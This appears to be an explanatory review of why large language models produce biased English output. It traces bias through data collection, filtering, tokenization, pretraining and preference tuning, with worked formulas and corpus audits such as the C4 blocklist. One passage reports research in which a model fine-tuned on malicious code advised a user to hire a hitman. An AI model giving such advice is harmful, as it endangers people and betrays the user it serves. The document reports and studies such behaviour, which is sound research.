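# Biased and harmful outputs of large language models in English: how training data and model-building methods combine

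## What counts as a biased output, and how a language model is made

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. It computes how probable each possible next word is, given the words so far, and by adding one word after another it can answer questions, write stories or correct someone's English. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Their output is sometimes prejudiced. For example, a story may give a character a job that fits a stereotype, or a corrected letter may no longer sound like the person who wrote it. Researchers agree that this happens but disagree about the cause. Some blame the text the models learn from, while others blame the methods engineers use to turn that text into a product.

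### Biased outputs, stereotypes and rewrites

A *biased output* is text that treats or portrays people differently according to their group in a way that someone judges unjustified. For example, a landlord might have a model draft replies to two applicants with the same income and references. The model invites Connor to view the apartment but asks Abdullahi for a guarantor. The two prompts are a *matched pair* because they differ only in the name, so the difference between the replies comes either from the name or from chance. Researchers repeat such tests many times to rule out chance.

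*Stereotyped generation* is new text in which a model gives people traits, jobs or fates based on their group. For example, a teacher might ask for twenty stories about a girl from Lagos and twenty about a girl from Oslo, and find that the girl from Lagos is poor in eighteen and the girl from Oslo in none. Each story may be inoffensive on its own, so a reader who sees only one will not notice the pattern. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) count text as stereotyping a group when it portrays the members as alike, sets them apart from other people, and treats the shared trait as a mark of really belonging. Praise can also stereotype, as in stories where every Asian pupil excels at mathematics.

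A *harmful rewrite* is an edit of a person's own text that changes, removes or demeans their identity or meaning when nobody asked for that. For example, a woman writes "me and my wife was at the picnic," asks for a grammar check, and receives "my husband and I were at the picnic." The edit corrects the grammar but makes the sentence false. ChatGPT's change of a surname, discussed in a later section, is another example. An edit causes *erasure* when it removes the words or features that mark a group, dialect or identity. Corvi and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any text that makes a social hierarchy look simpler than it is, such as a denial that bisexuality exists. In rewriting, much depends on the request, since asking for the formal English of a job application invites some standardizing, while asking for typos to be fixed does not.

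### Two kinds of harm, and the need for a norm

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) sorted 146 papers on bias in language technology by the kind of harm each addressed. A system causes *allocational harm* when it distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between social groups. The landlord's letters are an example, because Abdullahi may lose an apartment. A system causes *representational harm* when it shows some groups in a less favorable light, demeans them or fails to recognize that they exist. The stories about Lagos do this, even if nobody loses a resource or opportunity because of them.

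Representational harms can contribute to allocational harms. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), skewed descriptions in training text can lead a model to encode assumptions about who is employable or creditworthy, and these assumptions matter once a company uses the model to make decisions. Researchers have assumed this link more often than they have measured it. Of the 146 papers, 30 cited allocational harms as a motivation, and only four proposed a technique to measure or reduce them.

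Calling an output biased implies that the system should have done something else, so anyone who makes that claim should explain what it should have done and why. Word counts alone cannot settle whether an output is biased. Blodgett and colleagues found that 32% of the papers they surveyed had no apparent normative motivation. Papers used the same term, "racial bias," for models that placed African American names close to unpleasant words, programs that gave sentences with such names different emotion scores, and filters that rated tweets in African American English as more offensive. These behaviors harm different people in different ways, and fixing one may not fix the others.

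Whether an output counts as biased depends on the norm used to judge it. Suppose that nine in ten nurses in a country are women, and that a model makes nine in ten of its fictional nurses women. The model fully meets a norm of accuracy but badly violates a norm that fiction should not tie a job to a sex. If the model makes every nurse a woman, it violates both norms, and the excess over nine in ten is *amplification*, meaning output measurably more skewed than the data or population it is compared with.

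Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, offers a formal definition of bias that makes the norm explicit. Let $P(o \mid r_f(a))$ be the probabilities that a system gives to its possible outputs $o$ when it uses everything it represents about an input $a$. Let $P(o \mid r_n(a))$ be the probabilities when it lacks the information it ought not to use, such as an applicant's ethnicity. The divergence $D$ between these two distributions measures how much the forbidden information affects the output probabilities. (Resnik's formula takes the inverse, $1/D$, which would give an infinite score to a system that ignored the forbidden information; $D$ itself fits the idea better.) Someone has to define $r_n$ by deciding which information is off limits for the task, and people in different cultures and trades decide differently. This causes practical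 problems. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) reports interviews with 12 practitioners whose job was to test systems for representational harm. They wanted to use the publicly available tests but often could not.

### From web text to assistant

Most companies keep their methods for building language models secret, but the Allen Institute for AI has published its methods in full. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the process from collecting web pages to producing the finished assistant. Its figures indicate the scale of the work needed to build a family of fairly small models.

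Making a language model starts with *collecting* text, mostly from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The Olmo team used 104 snapshots of the archive and began with 252.6 billion documents. Web pages make up 76% of the final training text and academic PDFs about 14%, while Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks supply 0.04%. Bias can enter at this stage because people who write a lot online end up describing those who write little.

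*Filtering* came next. Rules removed spam, adult sites, repetitive pages and documents of extreme length, and a language classifier kept only documents with English text. This left 38.8 billion documents, or 9.7 billion after duplicates were removed. Another classifier then scored each document for quality. Its examples of good text came from instruction and chatbot data and from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and its examples of bad text came from a general web collection. Such a classifier gives higher scores to text that resembles its good examples, so it can reject a community's ordinary way of writing as poor quality. Finally, the team trained many small models on different mixtures of topics and chose the proportions predicted to give the best test results, which sharply raised the share of science and software. Data and method are therefore hard to separate, because the data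 that a model sees is the product of such choices.

*Tokenization* cuts text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Forms that are common in the text used to build the tokenizer tend to be split into fewer tokens than rarer forms, which can introduce a bias. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compared 1,813 matched American and British forms. Where the two countries use different words, the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o needed an average of 2.21 tokens for the American word and 2.57 for the British one. Developers also reuse each other's tokenizers. StableLM-2, from a British company, splits every tested form exactly as GPT-4 does.

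In *pretraining*, the longest stage, the model reads trillions of tokens and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, so as to make the average surprise at each next token as small as possible:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_t$ is the token that came next and $p$ is the probability the model gave it. Olmo 3 was trained this way on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and developing the pretrained model took over 90% of all the computing. Bias can enter because a stereotype that helps predict the next token lowers the quantity above, just as a fact does.

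A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. The later stages, together called *post-training*, turn it into an assistant. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines the first stage, *fine-tuning on examples*, as continued next-token prediction on pairs of a prompt and a suitable response. The collection of examples for two earlier Olmo models held 939,344 prompts. Whoever writes or selects the responses decides what a good answer sounds like, so the model can pick up their habits of speech.

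*Preference tuning* trains the assistant towards answers that people like better. In the classic version, judges compare pairs of answers, a second model (the *reward model*) learns to score answers as the judges would, and the assistant then learns to earn high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the chosen and rejected answers. Either method can pass the judges' prejudices on to the assistant, and an average score may not reveal them. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that Skywork-8B, a reward model, had a nearly neutral overall score of −0.037 on a test of stereotypes. It favoured stereotypes about gender (−0.560) and occupation (−0.315) but disfavoured those about race (+0.289) and religion (+0.416).

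*Reinforcement learning on checkable answers* uses a rule instead of a judge. A program checks whether the sum is right or the code runs, and the model learns from the result. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats bias in this kind of reward as a mistake in the checker's specification. A simple example would be a checker that accepts "color" but marks "colour" wrong.

Two steps remain before a user sees any output. *Compression* reduces the computing resources needed to run the finished model, for instance by storing its parameters with fewer digits. The model learns about rare names and small dialects from few examples, so rounding could damage that knowledge first. *Decoding* picks the next token from the model's probabilities. If the model gives "she" 60% and "he" 40%, a product that always picks the most probable word will write "she" every time.

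### The claim in three parts

The claim under test is that the training text is skewed, that the methods add their own skew, and that the two *compound*, so that a later step adds to, sharpens or hides a bias from an earlier one. Each part could be false while the others hold. If developers trained several models on the same text by different methods and all of them showed the same stereotypes to the same degree, the methods would add nothing. If a model trained on balanced text still favored one group, the text could not be the source. Compounding is the hardest part to establish because it requires measurements before and after a step. It also includes hiding a bias. For example, preference tuning might teach a model to avoid insults but leave its stories just as biased, which would make the bias harder to see. The dispute over whether bias is just a "data problem" depends on these distinctions.

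### Why English is the telling case

*Lost in Translation* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, uses "resourcedness" to mean the volume, quality and diversity of the training text available in a language. English leads every other language by "multiple orders of magnitude." In August 2026, 49.5% of websites were in English and 6.0% were in Spanish, the second most common language, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*. English can make up an even larger share of training text, with Nayeem and Rafiei giving about 93% for GPT-3 and 90% for Llama 2. In December 2024, Common Crawl began a project to reduce the overrepresentation of English in its archive.

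Some evidence suggests that models behave worst where they have the least training text, and that more text would fix this. In *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes*, Saeed, Abdul-Mageed and Shehata (2025) introduced DebateBias-8K, a set of 8,400 prompts, and used it to generate 100,800 debates from four models in seven languages. Each prompt required the model to present one of five groups (Western, Arab, South Asian, Indian, African) as modern and another as stereotyped. In debates on economic development, GPT-4o gave Africans the stereotyped role 58.4% of the time in English and 77.3% in Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole with far less written text. For DeepSeek, the share rose from 40.4% to 72.2%.

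The same data contain exceptions. Claude cast Africans in that role only 7.0% of the time in Pidgin. In the debates on terrorism, all four models gave the stereotyped role to Arabs somewhat less often in Pidgin than in English. The English figures ranged from 89.3% for GPT-4o to 99.5% for Claude. Since the prompt requires a stereotyped group, the percentages measure which group a model picks and give little indication of how often it would stereotype anyone without being asked.

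Other comparisons give the shortage theory less support. For *SHADES*, Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues (2025) had native and fluent speakers collect 304 stereotypes and translate them into 16 languages. They then measured how much more likely a model was to produce each stereotype than a contrasting sentence. Results differed by model and language, with no sign that they depended on how much text was available in each language. In the comparison of English with Chinese, the highest average score for gender stereotypes came from the largest Qwen2 model in Chinese, a language with plenty of data. The assistant versions gave no meaningful answers in Arabic, Bengali, Hindi or Marathi, so they would show few stereotypes in those languages.

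*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of whether bias depends on the amount of training text in a language. The researchers gathered about 650,000 stories from 23 models in ten languages and had a panel of people judge the recurring associations between groups and traits. Every model produced harmful associations. Their number was highest in Italian and Dutch and had no clear relation to the size of a language's training corpus. Harmful associations also persist in English, despite its abundant training text. None of the ten languages has as little text as Pidgin, however, so scarcity may still increase harmful associations in languages with very little text.

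The shortage theory is harder to dismiss when it is applied to particular varieties of English rather than to English as a whole. A *variety* is a rule-governed form of the language that a community shares. Standard American English is the variety that US schools teach, African American English is the one that many Black Americans speak, and Indian and Nigerian English have their own rules too. These varieties have very unequal shares of the text. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) found African American English in as few as 0.007% of the documents in one widely used open corpus. *DiaLLM* (2026) assembled usable text from 18 national and regional varieties in the International Corpus of English, which came to about 20 million tokens, or roughly one for every 300,000 in Olmo 3's training mix. That comparison somewhat understates how much text exists in these varieties, since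 the web also holds a great deal of unlabeled Indian and Nigerian English.

### The kinds of evidence

Every step in making a language model affects the finished product's outputs, so even a large collection of bad outputs can't show how much the data and the methods each contributed. Separating their effects requires changing one step while keeping the others the same, which is expensive and usually possible only with open models. Most of the evidence comes from other kinds of studies, which answer narrower questions.

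| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Why would text prediction reproduce stereotypes, and how could later steps sharpen them? | Whether this happens in a given model |
| Audits of training text and filters | Who is in the text, how do they appear, and what did the filters remove? | What a model makes of the text |
| Training experiments | At which stage does a bias appear, and what changes it? | Whether small open models stand for large commercial ones |
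| Dialect experiments | Does one meaning get different treatment in two varieties of English? | Which step is responsible |
| Prompt experiments | Which traits, jobs and fates does a model give to which groups? | Which step is responsible |
| Rewriting experiments | What does a model change besides the errors? | Whether the writer minds |
| Cases from deployed systems | Do such outputs reach real users? | How common they are |
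| Studies with people | How do readers and writers judge the outputs, and do the outputs change what they think or do? | Where the outputs come from |
| Trials of remedies | Does the bias shrink when developers change a suspected cause? | Whether the remedy removed the cause or covered it up |

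## Theory: why text prediction reproduces stereotypes and how later steps can sharpen them

A language model lowers its training loss by matching human text, and human text contains stereotypes. In a position paper, Resnik draws the unusually strong conclusion that harmful bias is "an inevitable consequence arising from the design of any large language model," at least as engineers now build such models. If that is right, cleaner data and better preference tuning can change where the bias appears but cannot remove it.

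### Resnik's argument

Resnik starts from a neutral sense of "bias," an inclination that exists before anyone looks at the case at hand. Let $P(o)$ be the probabilities that a system gives its outputs when it ignores the input, and $P(o \mid a)$ the probabilities when it takes the input $a$ into account. Bias is then

$$B = \frac{1}{D\big(P(o \mid a)\,\|\,P(o)\big)}$$

If the input hardly changes the output, the divergence $D$ is close to zero and $B$ is very large. By this measure, a lender who rejects every applicant without reading the forms is infinitely biased. Bias in this neutral sense can be harmless, and every learner needs some starting assumptions. It becomes harmful in the sense defined in the previous section when the output depends on information that a norm rules out. The inverse of $D$ suits the neutral sense, where a small divergence means that the learner pays little attention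 to the input, but it fits the harmful sense poorly.

The argument itself begins with what makes a language model good. Resnik treats a language as a probability distribution $p_L$ over strings of words, and a model $p_M$ as an approximation to it. The average surprise that pretraining minimizes has two parts:

$$H(p_L, p_M) = H(p_L) + D(p_L\,\|\,p_M)$$

The first part is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can change. The second is the distance between the model and human text. Training can lower only this second part, which reaches zero only when the model matches human text exactly, including its prejudices.

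Suppose that the training text refers to a nurse as "she" nine times in ten. A model that gives "she" a probability of 90% has an average surprise of 0.33, compared with 0.69 at 50% and 0.47 at 99%, so training pushes the model towards 90% from either side. Average surprise is lowest when the model copies the skew exactly. If a finished model exaggerates the skew, the cause must be something other than the objective, such as an imperfect fit to the text or a later step.

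Resnik then argues that writers draw on grammar and everyday physics, but also on racial and gender stereotypes, extreme nationalism and misinformation. A model that predicts their words well has probably picked up much of this hidden structure, because it helps with prediction. The model can learn some of it through indirect links. Texts rarely mention *Les Misérables* and the battle of Thermopylae together, but both often appear near the word "outnumbered," so a model can connect them. It could likewise connect a surname with a trait that no single sentence ascribes to it, so a filter that deletes openly prejudiced sentences might leave the connection in place.

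The training objective treats definitions, harmless generalizations and generalizations that can support stereotypes alike, as word patterns that lower the loss. For example, an American nurse is a healthcare worker, probably wears blue at work, and probably wears a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of what "nurse" means. The other two are facts about the present day. Nobody minds a guess based on the blue clothing, but a party guest who assumed that a woman in a dress was likelier to be a nurse than a man in a suit would be applying a stereotype.

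Resnik doubts that preference tuning can supply the missing distinction, for several reasons. Judges of harmful output have to rely on their own sense of what is offensive, so the prejudices of a fairly small group replace those of an enormous number of writers. Norms also change, sometimes faster than companies release models. Within months of the #MeToo disclosures of October 2017, US states had introduced 40 pieces of legislation on sexual harassment. Finally, developers keep the tuned model close to the pretrained one, because without this constraint it can drift into gibberish that happens to earn a high reward. They therefore cannot push hard against the bias without risking the model's usefulness.

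Nobody can see what else the tuning changes. Resnik cites an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write malicious code, and one model then advised a user who had had enough of her husband to consider hiring a hitman. Resnik compares tuning to squeezing a balloon, since suppressing a problem in one place can make it appear in another. The main example is the covert prejudice against African American English that Hofmann and colleagues found in models whose overt opinions were polite.

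### Whether "inevitable" follows

Resnik is right that the objective contains no term for what a model ought to say, but a model might still learn how the three statements differ, because text contains evidence of the difference. Writers mention male nurses, and women doctors who complain that patients mistake them for nurses, but they almost never mention a nurse who has nothing to do with healthcare. A model that predicts such text well could represent healthcare as a fixed part of being a nurse and sex as variable. Resnik concedes that the paper does not prove otherwise and fairly asks for a counterargument or for evidence beyond the model's own answers, so the question remains open. The argument still supports the narrower conclusion that pretraining does not reward a model for acting on the distinction, even if the model can draw it.

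The paper ends with objections from reviewers and colleagues. One objection was that harmful bias may not do much damage. Resnik looked for systematic studies of actual harm and found hardly any, but replied that signs of potential harm are enough to delay a drug. Another objection was that people are biased too. Resnik answered that society has experience countering human prejudice (many Black American parents prepare their children for encounters with the police) but little experience countering bias in models, and that engineers can change a model's design. When asked what evidence would be convincing, Resnik replied that the question should not be solely empirical, because good test scores mean little until researchers understand the mechanism. This makes the thesis hard to refute, since even a model that passed every current benchmark would not be evidence against it.

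Resnik also states that the argument assumes one general-purpose model, a huge and mostly unselected sample of human text, and no evidence besides text. The "inevitable" conclusion depends on these assumptions and could change if they do. Developers already select their training text to some extent. The Olmo team, for example, discarded most of the documents it collected, though it did so to improve quality rather than to remove prejudice.

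*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under mild conditions, any language model can be produced from any other by tuning it with some reward. In theory, then, some reward would turn a stereotyping model into any fairer one that an engineer could specify. But the formula for this reward contains the fairer model's own probabilities, so the engineer would need to know those probabilities in advance. Human judges' preferences are not guaranteed to come close to this reward.

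### Is bias a data problem?

Resnik attributes bias to the text and the training objective together. Sara Hooker's *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* (2021) argues against the belief, held by many researchers, that the text alone is responsible.

A good argument supports the belief that a model's bias comes from its data. The pretraining objective has no term for any group. If someone swapped "he" and "she," and every other mark of sex, throughout the training text and ran the same training again, the model's stereotypes about men and women would swap too. A method that treats groups alike cannot by itself determine which group the model insults, so the direction of the bias has to come from the data. This also applies to preference tuning, because the judges' choices are data too. On this view, an engineer who wants different outputs should change the text or the judges,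 because any other fix leaves the cause of the bias in place.

Hooker's case concerns the size of the harm more than its direction. Groups have different amounts of data, so the same rule can affect them unequally. Hooker's examples are the length of training and the use of differential privacy. Models tend to learn common patterns early and rare ones late, so a shorter run can reduce accuracy more for a small group than for a large one. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single record leaves a recognizable trace, and the noise can hide a pattern that only a few records support. The swap argument still holds, since whichever group is smaller will suffer, but how much it suffers now depends on the engineer's choice.

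Hooker also doubts that repairing the data is practical. Reweighting a data set requires knowing beforehand which attribute causes the problem and having labels for that attribute and all its proxies. *Bias in the Machine?* adds that a system may infer the attribute from its proxies even when the labels are complete. Web text seldom has a label for the writer's ethnicity, and dialect is an obvious proxy for it.

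Prejudice in the data can produce the opposite bias in the system. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) analyzes an economic model in which this happens. Suppose a prejudiced lender approves applicants from one group only if they make an exceptional impression in person, which the files do not record. Those borrowers then repay unusually well, so an algorithm trained on the repayments rates their group too favorably, and this effect grows with the lender's prejudice. The reversal depends on an outcome, here repayment, that the prejudiced person does not decide. A language model has no such outcome to learn from in pretraining, because it is trained to predict the prejudiced sentence itself.

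The disagreement is partly about wording. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical analysis, separates where bias enters from who is responsible for it, and concludes that bias can enter through data gathering, algorithm design and model building. Even when bias is a "data problem", a company that chose its training text is responsible for it. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) cites Resnik's claim with approval, but it too lists a model's architecture and decoding, along with the data, as sources of bias.

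### How data and reward add up

For preference tuning, a short calculation shows how the two sources combine. Fix a prompt. Let $p_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives to answer $y$, let $r(y)$ be the reward, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Developers look for the probabilities $p$ that maximize

$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

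The first sum is the average reward, and the second measures the drift. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the solution step by step. Add a multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the probabilities summing to one, and set the derivative for each answer to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $p(y)$ gives

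$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)\,\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

For two answers A and B, the constants cancel:

$$\log\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} = \log\frac{p_0(A)}{p_0(B)} + \frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}$$

The left side is the log-odds of A against B. It is the sum of two terms, one from the starting model and one from the reward.

Suppose a story needs a pronoun for a surgeon, and the pretrained model gives "he" a probability of 70% and "she" 30%. The judges slightly prefer the "he" version, by 0.5 points of reward, which means they pick it 62% of the time under the standard model of such comparisons. Let $\beta$ be 0.25. The product then samples at a *temperature* of 0.5, a decoding setting that squares the odds by dividing the log-odds by 0.5.

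| Stage | Log-odds of "he" | Share of "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.85 | 70% |
| After tuning, judges favor "he" by 0.5 | 2.85 | 94.5% |
| The same, sampled at temperature 0.5 | 5.69 | 99.7% |
| After tuning, judges favor "she" by 0.5 | −1.15 | 24% |
| The same, sampled at temperature 0.5 | −2.31 | 9% |

In a thousand stories, the number of women surgeons falls from 300 to 55 and then to about 3. Men outnumbered women 70 to 30 in the text, and the judges favored men 62 to 38, but the bias compounds across the steps until men outnumber women 99.7 to 0.3.

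The same arithmetic can also counteract a skew in the data. If judges favor "she" by 0.5, the share of "he" falls from 70% to 24%, overshooting the even split that a gap of about 0.21 would have produced. If judges have no preference, the share stays at 70%. Skywork-8B, the reward model in the previous section, favored gender stereotypes and disfavored racial ones, so tuning with it should strengthen a model's gender stereotypes and weaken its racial ones.

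The two terms may not be independent, because developers usually start a reward model from a language model. Christian and colleagues compared ten reward models built on Llama or Gemma, the open model families of Meta and Google. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a Gemma-based reward model gave its top scores to variants of "Love." A Llama-based model that the same developer trained on the same preference data gave its top scores to variants of "Freedom." On 27 positive prompts of this kind, the Llama-based models ranked words about achievement higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. The pattern reversed on 27 negative prompts, such as those asking for the worst thing ever, as expected if the two groups reward different values. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models differed in the same way. If reward models also inherit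 stereotypes about groups of people, a developer who tunes an assistant with a reward model from the same model family will tend to get two terms with the same sign. This is a conjecture, because Christian and colleagues did not test such stereotypes.

### Preference collapse and the liking for typical text

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, draw a more alarming conclusion from the same formula. They want an assistant to match its judges in proportion: if 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, it should pick apples 70% of the time. Let $q(A)$ be the share of judges who prefer A. With $\beta = 1$, the tuned model gives

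$$p(A) = \frac{p_0(A)\,q(A)}{p_0(A)\,q(A) + p_0(B)\,q(B)}$$

where $p_0(A)$ and $p_0(B)$ are now shares of the two-answer total. This equals $q(A)$ only if the starting model is evenly split, or if everyone agrees. If the starting model gives A 99% and 70% of the judges prefer B, the tuned model still gives A about 98%. As $p_0(A)$ approaches 1, the judges' views stop mattering, even with a perfect reward model. Xiao and colleagues call this *preference collapse*.

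Xiao and colleagues measured how lopsided the probabilities of real starting models are by drawing two random answers to each prompt and comparing their probabilities, using the small models Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. Usually one answer was vastly more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They note that length may be the reason. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks with every added word, and a long answer is improbable compared with a short one whatever either says. The test therefore shows extreme odds between individual answers, but not between all stories about male surgeons and all stories about female ones, which is the comparison that matters for stereotypes.

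Xiao and colleagues also tried a different penalty that favors variety. It reduced the mismatch between assistant and reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The new penalty worked only after they limited it to plausible answers. Without that limit, the perplexity of OPT-1.3B's text (roughly, how close it is to random) was 2,344, against about 7 under the ordinary penalty. This supports Resnik's point that the drift penalty protects a model's useful knowledge. An assistant that perfectly matched prejudiced judges would also be prejudiced, so proportional matching is itself a norm that needs to be defended.

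*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the starting model gives every answer some probability, the tuned model does too at the ideal solution, so complete collapse cannot occur there. But if a given kind of surgeon appears in only 0.3% of a model's stories, someone who reads ten of them will probably not see one.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the loss of variety to the judges' taste. Psychologists have found that people prefer what is familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues therefore split the reward into an answer's true quality and a bonus for typical text, with the pretrained model's own probability as the measure of typicality:

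$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log p_0(y)$$

They leave room for noise as well, which cancels out. Putting this reward into the earlier solution gives

$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\big(r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta\big)$$

Among answers of equal quality, tuning raises the pretrained odds to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$, so any positive $\alpha$ makes the answers that were already more likely after pretraining even more likely. This happens even if the judges have no opinion about men, women or surgeons, as long as they slightly prefer the more ordinary answer.

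The main test used HelpSteer, a collection of answers rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings and found that raters tended to score an answer as more helpful when a pretrained model gave it a higher probability per token. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the surgeon's 70% would become about 94%. That figure is only an illustration, because the estimate comes from averages over long answers and the example concerns a single word. Equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, so part of $\alpha$ may reflect a preference for clearer writing.

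In four other data sets, the preferred answer was also the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This evidence is weaker because GPT-4 judged the answers in one set and the comparison did not control for correctness.

The tuned model seems to keep what it learned from the text. When Zhang and colleagues asked models directly for a US state, the models repeatedly named a few, such as California and Texas. They then asked Claude 4 Sonnet for states together with probabilities, and those probabilities, averaged over ten trials, came close to the states' frequencies in an open pretraining corpus.

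Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias a cause in the data, and Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse a bias of the algorithm, although both work from the same equation. The exponent $1+\alpha/\beta$ combines the judges' taste ($\alpha$) with the developer's setting ($\beta$). If $\alpha$ is zero, no choice of $\beta$ sharpens the odds between equally good answers, and if $\beta$ is very large, the judges' taste hardly matters. Because the sharpening depends on both together, it can't be divided into a share for each.

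### From the formula to real models

Training can miss the ideal solution that the formula describes. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests on bigram models, which predict each token from only the one before it, with a reward that depended only on whether an output was valid. All valid outputs earned the same reward, so the formula would keep their relative odds. With a weak penalty ($\beta = 0.02$), 99.6% of outputs were valid, but most of the variety was gone. The models were too simple to represent the ideal solution, and training drove them to a few reliably valid outputs instead.

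Researchers also disagree about which part of the objective causes the problem. Xiao and colleagues blame the penalty, because it carries over the starting model's skew. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to the pursuit of the highest average reward, which it says the penalty counteracts. Both effects follow from the formula, since a large $\beta$ preserves the skew of the text and a tiny one sends nearly all the probability to whichever answer scores best. It is hard for outsiders to work out where a commercial assistant falls between these extremes, since they rarely know its $\beta$, its rewards or how early its developers stopped training.

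Measurements of finished models don't show one consistent pattern either. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that on prompts where every option should have been equally likely, models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts the log-odds exceeded 14, or more than a million to one. The paper attributes this to training in following instructions rather than to gaps in the data or social prejudice. When a model makes every surgeon a man, the cause may therefore include a general inability to vary its answers as well as what it learned about surgeons.

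*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models, instead of collapsing, produce answers more varied than the target they should match. Fine-tuning on examples can bring both these models and collapsed ones closer to the target. The equations cannot predict whether a given model's answers will be too uniform or too varied, or by how much.

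## Audits of English training text and of the filters that select it

The equations in the previous section start from a pretrained model's odds, which it learned from its training text. An audit examines that text directly. Nobody can read hundreds of millions of documents, so auditors draw a sample and estimate who wrote it and whom it mentions. They usually do this with tools such as a classifier that predicts a page's dialect or a database that lists the sex and birthplace of well-known people. Then they run a filter on the sample and compare what it removes with what it keeps for each group.

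### The C4 blocklist

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) carried out one of the first such audits. They audited C4, a corpus that other researchers had built from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot to train the model T5. The builders dropped lines without final punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages that a language detector rated less than 99% likely to be English. They also dropped every page that contained any word from a public list of "bad" words. The list was originally made to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. It includes "sex," "porn" and various slurs, among them one that many Black speakers use with each other without offense.

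The blocklist cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million. It removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, probably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by topic. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

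The list was more likely to remove documents that mentioned a sexual orientation than documents that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The auditors read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. So the list mostly removed what its users wanted to remove, but it also removed a good deal of ordinary writing about gay and lesbian people.

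To study dialect, the auditors used a classifier that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets and US census data for the places the tweets came from. The classifier estimates the probability that a document is in African American English, Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English or something else. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents labeled African American English and 32% of those labeled Hispanic-aligned, but only 6.2% of those labeled White-aligned.

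### How one filter step changes a group's share

Let $s$ be a group's share of the documents before a filter, $a$ the fraction of its documents that pass, and $b$ the fraction of all other documents that pass. Its share afterwards is

$$s' = \frac{s\,a}{s\,a + (1-s)\,b}$$

In C4 before the blocklist, African American English made up about 0.11% of documents, according to Deas and colleagues. Nearly all the other documents are White-aligned, so 93.8% is a fair value for $b$. For every million documents, the blocklist then has this effect:

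| | African American English | All other documents |
|---|---|---|
| Before the blocklist | 1,100 | 998,900 |
| Pass rate | 58% | 93.8% |
| After the blocklist | 638 | 936,968 |

The share falls from 0.11% to 0.068%, which agrees with the 0.07% that both audits measured in the finished corpus.

The filter multiplies the group's odds by $a/b$, here 0.62, whatever the starting share. This adds a constant of −0.48 to the log-odds, just as a reward difference adds a constant in preference tuning. A second, independent filter with the same pass rates would lower the combined factor to 0.38, but real filters overlap, and the second would often flag pages that the first had already removed. Deas and colleagues also counted a somewhat smaller loss than the first audit, from 447,032 documents to 280,604, or 37%.

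In this example, the blocklist explains little of the scarcity of African American English. Without the blocklist, the dialect would still have made up only about one document in 900.

### Which English the corpora hold, and how faithfully

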